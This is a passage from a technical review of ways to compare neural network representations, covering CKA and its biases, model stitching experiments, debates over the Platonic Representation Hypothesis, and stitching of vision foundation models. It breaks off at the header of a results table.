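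Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find patterns that would be tedious to find by stitching. Wider networks resembled each other more. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, had similar early layers and less similar late ones. When they made a network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising less than halfway through the network, which confirmed the CKA result. Replacing one of those later layers would probably succeed, but only because the layer did so little.

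### Low scores for working activations, high scores for noise

Passing the layer test shows that CKA can recognise the same depth in two networks, but not that it can predict whether one layer can replace another. Csiszárik and colleagues tested this directly by stitching a ResNet to itself. The stitching layer started as the identity, so the stitched network was initially the same as the original. They then trained the stitching layer to keep the classifications correct while lowering the CKA between its output and the original activations.

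CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. In ordinary stitching between different ResNets, the converted activations had an average CKA of 0.92 with the receiver's own. By this measure, a network's own activations, slightly rearranged, were less like the originals than converted activations from another network were. Even without an adversarial loss, in ordinary task-loss matching on Tiny-10 starting from the least-squares map, CKA fell as the stitched network improved.

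This counts against CKA if it is used to judge whether the later layers can use the activations, because the drop in CKA wrongly suggested that they couldn't. But the altered activations did differ from those the later layers had trained on, and Balogh and Jelasity would say the flaw is in task-loss matching, which counts them as a match.

High CKA scores can also be misleading. Csiszárik and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues on networks that learn several tasks in a row. CKA stayed constant in these networks while their accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically.

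*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reports that Davari and colleagues found that shifting the activations of a subset of inputs changes the CKA score, and that targeted manipulation can move the score arbitrarily without altering what the network does. For example, moving the first of the four points above from (1, 0) to (11, 0) and leaving the other three alone lowers CKA with the original points to 0.54, because the distant point now dominates the table of dot products. If the next layer only checks whether the first coordinate is above 0.5, it still gives the same four answers.

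Murphy and colleagues themselves studied what happens when there are few inputs and many neurons. For two matrices of unrelated random numbers, each with N rows and P columns, an approximation they quote comes down to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, random activations already score 0.5, and with 100,000 neurons they score 0.99. In a space with that many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Each input is then similar only to itself, so both tables match, with large numbers on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Leaving out the comparisons of inputs with themselves corrects this. Kornblith and colleagues recommended a debiased version of CKA along these lines in an update to their paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that the ordinary version still appeared in publications.

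Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures, and ordinary CKA gave high scores. They then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. The scores for brain scans (fMRI) fell only slightly, and those for magnetic recordings (MEG) did not fall at all. Debiased CKA gave zero for the shuffled data and for the correctly paired MEG recordings, and a small positive score for the correctly paired fMRI scans.

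Other studies have tested similarity indices against something already known. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt noted that popular indices disagree even on whether deep networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations. They proposed judging an index by statistical tests of whether it responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores changes that do not. Han and colleagues (2023) simulated brain data from a known network and tested whether linear CKA could identify that network. Murphy and colleagues report that it did so fairly well, but only under unrealistically ideal conditions.

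### Stitching or CKA

Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is a better tool than CKA for studying representations, partly because CKA cannot distinguish useful features from useless ones. Adding 1,000 neurons with random values to a layer lowers CKA, even though the layer still contains everything it did before and a stitching layer can give the new neurons zero weight. In the four-point example, adding a single irrelevant neuron with the values 2, 2, −2 and −2 lowers CKA with the original layer to 0.17.

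CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show the one-way advantage of wide networks over narrow ones that stitching revealed. Between networks of very different width, CKA was 0.7 to 0.9, which shows only that the layers differ somewhat. CKA values are also harder to interpret than a stitching penalty of, say, three percentage points, because the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 has no clear meaning.

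Their last objection concerns CKA's invariances. CKA ignores rotations and reflections, which include shuffling the positions in an image's grid of activations in the same way for every image. This shuffling severely disrupts a convolutional network, because the next layer's filters detect patterns across neighbouring positions. Stitching with a 1×1 convolution reveals the damage, because the convolution cannot move activations between positions to undo the shuffle.

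Stitching and CKA can give quite different results for the same networks. CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer for the self-supervised and supervised CIFAR-10 networks that stitched together with little loss. Bansal and colleagues count it in favour of stitching that its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar things. This argument is weak because their experiments were supposed to test that intuition. The point about useless neurons is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what one expects to find.

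CKA still has some advantages over stitching. Bansal and colleagues concede that stitching takes more computation and depends on the choice of task, and that joining different architectures takes care. CKA needs no labels or task, and no training that might get stuck. It can compare every layer of one network with every layer of another, even if the networks share only their inputs. It also gives a layer a perfect score with itself, which task-loss matching often failed to do in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments. CKA makes sense for finding promising pairs of layers, which stitching can then test.

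### Training with CKA as the objective

CKA is differentiable, so gradient descent can maximise it, for example in distillation. A small student network usually has narrower layers than its teacher, so one cannot subtract their activations directly. The older solution is to train a linear projection from the student's layer to the teacher's together with the student. CKA does not require a projection because it compares tables of similarities between pairs of inputs, and these tables are the same size for both networks.

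Csiszárik and colleagues warn, however, that CKA is unsuitable for direct matching at a cut. The rotated points have a CKA of 1 with the original points, so a loss of 1 − CKA is already zero and training stops, even though the receiver is still getting the wrong activations. Every other rotation also has a CKA of 1, but only a few of these solutions work with the frozen later layers. Squared error avoids this problem because it compares the activations neuron by neuron.

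CKA's insensitivity to rotation does less harm when the later layers are also trained. In distillation, the student trains its own upper layers, which can adapt to whatever rotation the lower layers learn. But if you replace part of a network and train the replacement with a CKA loss, you need something else to fix the rotation, such as further training with the task loss. A later section describes a conversion of whole architectures that uses a CKA loss.

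Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, found another weakness. They prove that the CKA loss can be close to zero while the dot products between features, taken together, still differ a lot between teacher and student. As a replacement they suggest the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after the best possible rotation:

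the minimum over rotations and reflections Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Distances of this kind improved results by up to 2 percentage points over earlier methods when used as a distillation loss for the language models BERT and OPT. But the Procrustes distance ignores rotation by design, so it would help a frozen receiver no more than CKA would. It is useful at a cut only if one applies the best Q as the stitching layer, which is the restricted least-squares map that Csiszárik and colleagues had already tried.

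### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Similarity scores have also been used to support a much broader claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared representation, even when some learn from images and others from text. The paper argues that images and text both reflect the same world, so a network that models its data well enough ends up modelling that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

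Huh and colleagues extend the Anna Karenina picture from the previous section. They propose that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality, and they predict that networks will move closer to it as they improve. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. They cite stitching results from Lenc and Vedaldi and from Bansal and colleagues as early evidence.

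Their own evidence comes from a measure that only looks at neighbours. For each input i, find the k inputs whose activations are closest to it in network X, and call this set Nₓ(i). Do the same in network Y. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

the average over inputs i of |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

which is the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. To compare an image network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The image network gets the picture, the language model gets the caption, and the score shows whether pictures that are close together have captions that are close together.

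Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with the image networks. However, agreement for one typical pair was only 0.135 with k = 10, meaning that the networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average.

In 2026, three groups re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that part of the trend came from the size of the networks. Better models tend to be wider, and width inflates CKA for the reason Murphy and colleagues describe. In these comparisons, the widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Better models also tend to be deeper, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which rises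 by chance alone as the number of pairs grows.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired pictures with the wrong captions many times, recomputed the highest score each time, and used the results to set a threshold that scores from mismatched pairs rarely exceed. A calibrated score is zero at or below this threshold and 1 for a perfect match. Calibration reduced the correlation between the language model's quality and its linear CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45, and removed most of the upward trend. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, since the chance level of that score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, however wide the network is.

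They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry or even the distances between neighbours. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is about close neighbours. The original experiment used only 1,024 pictures, so ten neighbours made up about one percent of the collection, and even a picture's nearest match may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.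 When k stayed at one percent of the collection as it grew, the agreement between image and language models was stable.

The two kinds of network agree that a picture of a car belongs with other cars, but not on which car is most like it. Koepke and colleagues found the same split with other measures on ImageNet pictures with long captions. By CKA, image and language models agreed 83% to 92% as well as two image networks did. By a measure that ranks all pairs of inputs by similarity and compares the rankings, they agreed only 51% to 58% as well. Three directions carried about 80% of the weight in CKA, and those were the ones on which the networks agreed. The high CKA scores therefore reflect the formula's heavier weighting of large directions, which is a reason to be cautious about high CKA scores in general.

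They also tested the prediction on newer language models. Among models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks than those in the original study, agreement with the image network levelled off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The image network stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show what happens when the language and image models improve together.

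*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the other half of Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, that only local structure converges. You, Jang and colleagues argue that CKA differs from the nearest-neighbour score both in covering the whole collection of inputs instead of small groups and in using exact similarities instead of only group membership. To separate these two differences, they built a score that covers the whole collection but doesn't compare distances between networks. For each network, they compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input, and then count the links that the two networks' trees share.

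After the same calibration, this score also rose with the ability of the models. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the rise flattened out for both the tree and nearest neighbours. The failure to converge seems to lie more in exact distances than in large-scale structure. But the tree also captures local structure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Those links make up at least half of the tree, so its score partly overlaps with the neighbour score by construction.

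This debate does not settle whether a simple map could join an image network to a language model. Tripling the first coordinate in the four-point example changes the distances and even makes (0, −1) the nearest neighbour of (0, 1), but a linear map can undo the change exactly. Conversely, two networks may sort the same pictures into the same broad groups even though one has discarded details that the other's later layers depend on, and no map can restore those details.

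## Joining networks that use different information

One network can sort pictures of birds into species by shape, another can do it by plumage, and a third could sort the same species by song. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that model stitching often doesn't reveal such differences. This matters because trained networks often rely on shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If a network that relies on a shortcut stitches perfectly into one that doesn't, a good stitching score is weak evidence of what either has learned.

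### Colours and digits

Smith and colleagues coloured the backgrounds of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on, so a network could classify the pictures by shape, colour or both. To control which cue a network used, they trained ResNet-18 networks on altered versions of the data. They trained a "digit network" to identify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and a "colour network" to identify the background colour in the same kind of pictures. They trained a "plain-colour network" on coloured squares with no digit.

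They then joined the early layers of each network to the later layers of the digit network, at five depths. They used the same stitching layer as Bansal and colleagues and trained it on the task loss, with pictures in which colour and digit agree. The intact digit network classifies 97.8% of those pictures correctly. With the cut before the first block, accuracy was 99.9% when the early layers came from either the colour or the plain-colour network. At all five depths, every stitched network was more accurate than the intact digit network. By the usual criterion, a network that has only processed blank coloured squares is therefore compatible with one that learned to ignore colour. But at two of the five cuts, the number of independent directions in the digit network's activations just after the join clearly depended on which network supplied the early layers.

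These results may arise because the early layers of a colour network pass on the outline of the digit, even though its later layers never use it. Smith and colleagues therefore trained the stitching layer on plain coloured squares with no digits, labelled 0 for red, 1 for green and so on. The receiver was now a network trained on ordinary greyscale digits. The intact receiver classifies 99.0% of its own digits correctly. The stitched network classified 100% of the colours correctly at every depth, although its later layers had been trained only on digits.

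In another experiment, researchers cut a single network trained on greyscale digits and rejoined it to itself with a stitching layer trained on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The network's activations for a 7 must differ from those for an 8, or it could not tell them apart. The stitched network did about as well as the original at the later cuts but always lost some accuracy at the early ones. Other shifts gave similar results.

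Restricting the stitching layer did not reveal the mismatch either. Smith and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the layer's weights and compared two joins, one from a colour network into a digit network and one from the colour network back into itself. With a light penalty, both joins were at least 99.9% accurate at all six cuts. With a penalty ten times as strong, the accuracy of both became erratic, and the join into the digit network was more accurate than the join back into the colour network at four of the six cuts.

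Smith and colleagues report a weakness in these tests. Bansal and colleagues had used an untrained source to check that the stitching layer was not solving the task by itself. When Smith and colleagues sent plain colours through an untrained ResNet-18 and into the greyscale-digit receiver, accuracy was again 100% at every cut. A researcher who ran this control would know that the task was too easy to reveal anything about the source. Smith and colleagues argue that the result strengthens their case, because colours stay easy to separate even after passing through random layers, and stitching needs only that separation. The objection applies mainly to the colour experiments, so harder data make a better test.

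### Birdsong, stylised photographs and noise

For the harder tests, Smith and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks. One receiver had trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the texture that networks usually rely on no longer helps, so they must use shape. Another receiver had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They joined this second receiver to a source that processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

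The last test had no source network. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes got a random point in the space of activations at the cut, and each example of a class was its point plus a little random noise. The stitching layer had to turn these examples into activations that an ordinary ImageNet network would assign to the right class numbers.

The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses (top-1 accuracy) for each cut.

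| Source → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Noise clusters → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

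A join counts as successful if it reaches a baseline accuracy, usually that of the intact receiver on the data used for stitching. But the birdsong network gets only 6.6% of the photographs right, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, so almost any join would beat that baseline. Smith and colleagues therefore compared each join with the receiver's accuracy on its own task. The exception was the Stylized receiver, for which they used its accuracy on ordinary photographs because it was slightly higher.

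This baseline is stricter, but using it means comparing accuracies on different tasks. Scoring 88% on ten kinds of photograph, compared with 78% on ten kinds of birdsong, doesn't show the join improved anything. The comparison means even less for noise, since tight clouds of points are far easier to classify than photographs. The raw accuracies are more informative. A classifier trained only on birdsong can sort photographs with 88% accuracy after one small trained map, and an ImageNet classifier can sort random noise perfectly.

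Some of the joins failed. Those with the Stylized network as the source never came near the ImageNet receiver's 76.1%, though they would have passed at every cut under the weaker baseline of 7.2%. Smith and colleagues point out that the Stylized network is only 56.2% accurate on its own data, so its activations probably don't separate the classes well enough. The results at the last cut support this, since each join between these two networks comes fairly close to the source's own accuracy, with 74.3% against 76.1% for the ImageNet source and 49.2% against 56.2% for the Stylized source. The score seems to depend mostly on how well the source separates the classes, and much less on what the two networks have in common.

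The noise clusters failed at the first two cuts. Training used only 20 passes through the data and no tuning, so it's hard to tell whether no suitable map existed or training didn't find one. Noise also gave erratic results with VGG19, an older convolutional design without ResNet's shortcut connections. In the worst case, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's random starting weights.

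Smith and colleagues also tried autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. They joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The stitched network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits, and an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result. Smith and colleagues judged these outputs only by eye, but the experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to classifiers.

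### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think the joins worked largely because the source activations formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. At the last cut, just before the classifier, simple linear algebra shows why such clusters are enough for a join to work.

Suppose there are K classes, and the source activations for class k lie close to a centre cₖ, a vector with d entries. Let tₖ be any vector that the receiver's classifier assigns to class k, such as its own average activation for that class. Put the centres in the columns of a matrix C and the targets in the columns of a matrix G. If the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then C⁺C is the identity matrix, where C⁺ is again the pseudoinverse. The map

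W = GC⁺

then gives Wcₖ = tₖ for every class, so a single matrix sends each centre exactly to its target. It makes no difference what the clusters stand for, or which cluster goes with which target. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them, and a suitable matrix exists for every one. The shifted labels are just one of these pairings.

Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as classes. ResNet-50 meets this requirement on ImageNet, since it has 2,048 activations just before its classifier and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A random set of 1,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions is almost certain to be linearly independent.

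Real activations are spread around their centres, so the clusters also have to be far enough apart. An activation cₖ + e is mapped to tₖ + We, so it is classified correctly only if We is too small to move it into another class. Suppose class A has its centre at (1, 0) and class B at (1, 1), with targets (5, 0) for A and (0, 5) for B. The receiver picks whichever class has the larger coordinate. The matrix with rows (5, −5) and (0, 5) sends both centres to their targets. It sends a slightly misplaced B activation, (1.1, 0.9), to (1, 4.5), which the receiver still classifies as B.

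If B's centre moves to (1, 0.1), much closer to A's, the matrix has to stretch the small gap between them, and its rows become (5, −50) and (0, 50). An A activation that is 0.1 too high in the second coordinate then lands on (0, 5), the target for B.

For earlier cuts the argument is only suggestive. A 1×1 convolution applies the same matrix at every position of the grid, so it cannot freely set the activations for a whole picture. Before the second block of ResNet-18, Smith and colleagues' noise clusters had 64 channels on a 7×7 grid. Ten classes and 49 positions make 490 centres, and a matrix with 64 columns cannot send all of them to arbitrary targets. Nonlinear layers also follow the cut. However, the stitching layer can succeed without reaching particular targets, as long as the later layers can separate its outputs into ten groups, which they were trained to do.

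The experiments fit this account without proving it. Noise failed in the early layers of the ImageNet network, where the map has the least freedom, and worked in later ones. Smith and colleagues also doubled the noise level around each centre from 0.5 to 1 at one cut in a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. That is a small drop given that the centres' coordinates lay between 0 and 1, but clusters in thousands of dimensions can overlap in every coordinate and still be easy to separate.

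The final layers of trained classifiers tend to group each class into its own cluster. Any two good classifiers for the same classes should therefore stitch together well at the last cut, whatever features they use. Success at that cut in the 2021 experiments was close to guaranteed, so good results at earlier cuts are better evidence of shared features. Sources trained on completely random labels did badly because their clusters don't correspond to the real classes.

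Almudévar and Ortega reach the same conclusion from information theory. Let Z₁ be the source's activations, Z₂ the receiver's, and Y the correct label. They prove that if the receiver makes the best possible use of Z₂, and the stitching layer can be any function, then perfect stitching is possible exactly when

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0

Under this condition, the receiver's activations add no information about the label once the source's activations are known. When colour always matches the digit, colour alone determines the label, so the condition holds even for a source that encodes colour but nothing about shape. On this view, stitching worked as it should in the colour experiments, and it was a mistake to expect it to test anything beyond information about the label.

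They also found many pairs of layers in which the stitched network kept over 95% of the receiver's accuracy even though the source predicted the receiver's activations poorly. For this reason, *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) treats finding similar components and testing a combined network as separate problems.

Smith and colleagues also question Bansal and colleagues' claim that stitching can show that one network's layers are *better* than another's. The plain-colour source raised the digit receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which would make the plain-colour layers better. But the digit source also raised the plain-colour receiver's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, even though this added no new features.

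In all these cases the stitching layer was trained on pictures whose colour reveals the answer, but the digit network was not. Bansal and colleagues stitched using the same kind of pictures that the receiver had trained on, and a source trained on the same amount of data as the receiver gave no clear gain. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the colour experiments suggest, but an improvement after stitching counts as evidence of better features only with a control like theirs.

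### Deep layers feeding shallow ones

A few years earlier, Hernandez and colleagues trained sixteen small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the source to every block of the receiver and resizing the grids where necessary. A source layer worked with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, usually with about 90% accuracy, although they had expected it to work only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Joins from early source layers to late receiver layers were much less accurate. Untrained sources gave low accuracy except at the earliest cuts, so the stitching layer alone did not explain the high accuracy with trained sources.

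Hernandez and colleagues suggested that a stitching layer may only need to pass on the class, which a late layer represents clearly. They also considered a "hacking" hypothesis, in which the stitching layer feeds the receiver unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test it, they trained other stitching layers by direct matching and compared both kinds of output with the receiver's own activations. The outputs of the layers trained on the task loss were usually further from those activations, but not by the huge margin the researchers had expected, so the test was inconclusive.

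Balogh and Jelasity later found much clearer evidence of unnatural activations. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a separate network to detect out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike those the receiver normally produces there. They first trained this detector to classify the receiver's own activations for CIFAR-10 pictures, then trained it further on activations for unrelated pictures so that it would score the two groups differently. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a random stitched activation is scored as more unusual than a random natural one. A value of 0.5 means the detector cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can.

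One experiment stitched the eighth and last block of a ResNet-18 into the position after its first block, so that the signal passed through most of the network twice. The stitched network kept essentially all of the original's accuracy, but the AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.55 when the first block was stitched to itself. In the other direction, from the first block to the eighth, accuracy fell to 40% of the original.

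Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failure described in the first section, where task-loss matching often gave a layer a higher similarity score with another layer than with itself, to such activations. But the margins are often tiny. In the ResNet, many pairs of distant layers score between 0.98 and 1.00, so a small fluctuation can put the wrong layer first. The bigger problem is that the score barely distinguishes layers with very different functions.

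Comparisons between different networks gave similar results. In ResNets, task-loss matching found the corresponding layer 35.3% of the time, while CKA found it 96.1% of the time. Every method performed poorly in the vision transformers. Task-loss matching was right 10.0% of the time, barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve layers, and CKA was right 34.8% of the time.

### Matching activations instead of answers

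Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which does not push the stitching layer to produce unnatural activations. When a directly matched join worked well, the detectors classified its activations as natural. Direct matching also did well in tests based on those of Ding and colleagues. When Balogh and Jelasity gradually removed detail from ResNet layers trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the score and the damage was 0.92 for direct matching and 0.72 for CKA.

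Direct matching takes little compute, but it penalises harmless errors, so it can reject layers that would have worked. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from directly matched joins even after 30 passes through the data, whereas training with the task loss took four. When Balogh and Jelasity judged the match by accuracy, direct matching picked the corresponding ResNet layer only 66.4% of the time, still well short of CKA.

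Direct matching also doesn't solve the problem of clusters. The matrix W = GC⁺ directly matches the centres if its targets tₖ are the receiver's own average activations. Two networks that form tight clusters for the same classes will therefore match at the last cut, even if one relies on colour and the other on shape. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg observed this with networks that relied on different cues. Direct matching gave low agreement at many cuts, but agreement was high again in the deeper layers of convolutional networks and at the last cut in vision transformers.

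In *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) proposed a compromise that also compares activations at the receiver's later layers, but uses neither the labels nor the final output. They tested it with adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. Their ordinary ResNet-18 networks got about 94% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right and 0% of the altered ones. Their robust networks, which were also trained on altered pictures, got about 85% and 41%.

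Joining two ordinary networks and training the stitching layer on adversarial examples with the task loss produced a network that lost accuracy on normal pictures but gained some resistance to adversarial examples. Neither half had this resistance before, so the stitching layer must have created it. Functional latent alignment and direct matching did not show this effect, and functional latent alignment generally gave the more accurate stitched networks.

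It also complicates Balogh and Jelasity's explanation of the distant joins. Even without labels, functional latent alignment could join deep source layers to shallow receiver layers far better than the reverse, and the effect grew as the objective included more of the later layers. So unnatural activations cannot fully explain these joins. A late layer seems to keep most of the information the receiver needs to complete the task. The researchers suggest averaging the scores for both directions, which correctly identified corresponding layers when they stitched a network to itself.

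Functional latent alignment takes more computation than direct matching, because the stitching layer is trained by gradient descent and every picture must pass through the receiver's later layers. It can also still learn shortcuts. To test this, the researchers added a small marker for each class to the pictures used for stitching. Neither network had been trained on these markers. Task-loss matching learned to rely on them and did worse on clean pictures. Functional latent alignment mostly kept its accuracy on clean pictures, but it too used the markers in some joins between the deeper layers of an ImageNet network and a CIFAR-10 network.

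### Inputs that the source cannot tell apart

All the methods so far test whether the source's activations are good enough for the receiver on ordinary pictures. None of them asks which differences between pictures each network ignores. A colour network gives nearly the same activations for a red 0 and a red 7, while a digit network gives very different ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues built their 2026 method, invariance-aware stitching, on this difference. (A network's invariances are the changes to its input that leave its activations the same.)

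For each training picture x, the method constructs another input x′ that is almost identical to x as far as the source is concerned. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them in 200 small steps, each of which reduces

‖f_before(x′) − f_before(x)‖ / ‖f_before(x)‖

The result can look nothing like x, because it can differ in anything the source's early layers ignore. The stitching layer then trains on these constructed inputs, with the intact receiver's response to x′ as the target. The test uses ordinary pictures and measures how closely the stitched network's class probabilities match the intact receiver's.

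Suppose the source is a colour network, the receiver is a digit network, and x is a picture of a 0 on a red background. The constructed x′ would be reddish but need not contain a 0, so the receiver's response to it would probably not be "0". The stitching layer would learn to link red with that response, and on real pictures the stitched network's outputs would differ from the intact receiver's. If both networks relied on colour, each would respond similarly to x and x′, and the stitching layer would learn a map that also works on real pictures.

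This works only if the training target comes from the receiver. If the stitching layer is trained on the constructed inputs with the correct labels instead, it can again learn to link red with 0, because x′ still has the label of x. In the experiments, this version behaved much like ordinary stitching.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet. Agreement between networks that relied on different cues dropped much more sharply than under ordinary stitching. In the marker tests, every ordinary objective, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, was prone to using markers that neither network had trained on. With the constructed inputs, direct matching and functional latent alignment largely stopped using these markers, and direct matching was clearly better in the smaller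 vision transformer. Matching only the receiver's final output still used some of the markers.

In 2023 Balogh and Jelasity used ordinary stitching to argue that robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar in how they handle normal pictures. With invariance-aware stitching, the two kinds appeared less alike than they had with ordinary stitching. Pairs of robust networks had the highest agreement, a difference that ordinary stitching had not shown. The result held for both types of architecture and both datasets.

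Building the inputs takes the most computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so at 200 steps each, a single source and a single cut require 10 million picture updates. Training one of these networks took the same number of passes, although here each pass stops at the cut. ResNet-18 had nine cuts. Athanasiadis and colleagues also had to give up data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures, because a flipped x′ may no longer match x and rebuilding it every time would be too slow.

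The constructed inputs also match only approximately. As a check, the researchers stitched networks to themselves, giving one half x and the other half x′. Direct matching gave nearly perfect agreement, so the two inputs produced almost the same activations at the cut. But matching the final output failed this check in the larger vision transformer, even though the correct solution was to leave the activations unchanged.

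Low agreement can also occur between networks that use the same cues on real pictures. An input that starts as random pixels can stay unlike any photograph, and the two networks may respond to it differently. Robust networks could agree more partly because their training makes them less sensitive to small, unnatural changes in pixels. High agreement in invariance-aware stitching is strong evidence that two networks are alike, since they have to agree even on inputs that neither trained on, but low agreement may reflect differences that matter only for unnatural images.

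## Joining large vision models trained on different data

Vision foundation models are large networks trained on large collections of pictures so that others can reuse their features for many tasks. Most of the networks stitched so far in this report were trained on the same or similar pictures. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* tests whether stitching works for four foundation models that differ in their data, their training objective and whether their training included text.

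DINOv2 learned to produce consistent features for different crops of the same picture, using about 142 million pictures without labels or captions. DINOv3 is a newer model in the same family. CLIP learned to match each picture to its own caption and not to others, using about 400 million captioned pictures. SigLIP2 also learned to match pictures with text, in many languages, and was also trained on tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden parts of a picture.

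All four models are vision transformers with 24 layers. DINOv2 and CLIP split a 336-pixel-wide image into 14-pixel patches, while SigLIP2 and DINOv3 split a 384-pixel-wide image into 16-pixel patches. Both give a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so each token in one model covers the same part of the image as its counterpart in another. The stitching layer is a two-layer MLP applied to each token separately. Because it is nonlinear, it can fit relationships between representations that the affine maps in the earlier experiments could not.

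The main test used fMoW (Functional Map of the World), a collection of satellite images in 62 categories such as airfield, port and hospital. The test used 230 training images and 26 test images per category. With 1,612 test images in total, one percentage point is about 16 images.

No model had been trained to name these categories, so an intact receiver's accuracy could not serve as the baseline. The researchers instead used linear probes, freezing each model and training a linear classifier on its final features. DINOv2 scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 scored 53.5%.

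### Errors that grow through frozen layers

Task-loss matching failed badly at early cuts. With the first two layers of DINOv2 feeding the rest of SigLIP2, it reached 25.1%, less than half of SigLIP2's linear-probe score. The same kind of stitching layer reached 51.7% at this cut when the researchers trained it differently, so the layer had enough capacity, and task-loss training failed to find a much better solution.

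A likely reason is that 22 frozen layers separate the stitching layer from the classifier. At the start of training, the stitching layer's outputs look nothing like the activations those layers normally receive, so the error signal that comes back through them carries little information. Each image also supplies only one label out of 62.

Direct matching gives the stitching layer a target for every activation, but it measures error only at the cut, and later layers can amplify a small error. If each later layer of a 24-layer model increases the error by 10%, an error at layer 22 grows by a factor of 1.1² ≈ 1.2, while an error at layer 2 grows by a factor of 1.1²² ≈ 8. Direct matching does not account for which errors the later layers shrink and which they amplify.

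Final-feature matching (formula in the first section) measures the error after it has grown, by comparing the receiver's last internal features with those the intact receiver produces for the same image. The error signal still passes through the frozen layers, but each image now provides a long list of target numbers instead of one category. The method is closely related to functional latent alignment, which Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed the year before.

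In the full method, the researchers first train the stitching layer by final-feature matching, then continue training it with the task loss, keeping both models frozen throughout. The table gives percent accuracy on fMoW for cuts at different layers. The rows without a task loss use a linear probe on the stitched model's final features.

| Join and training | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
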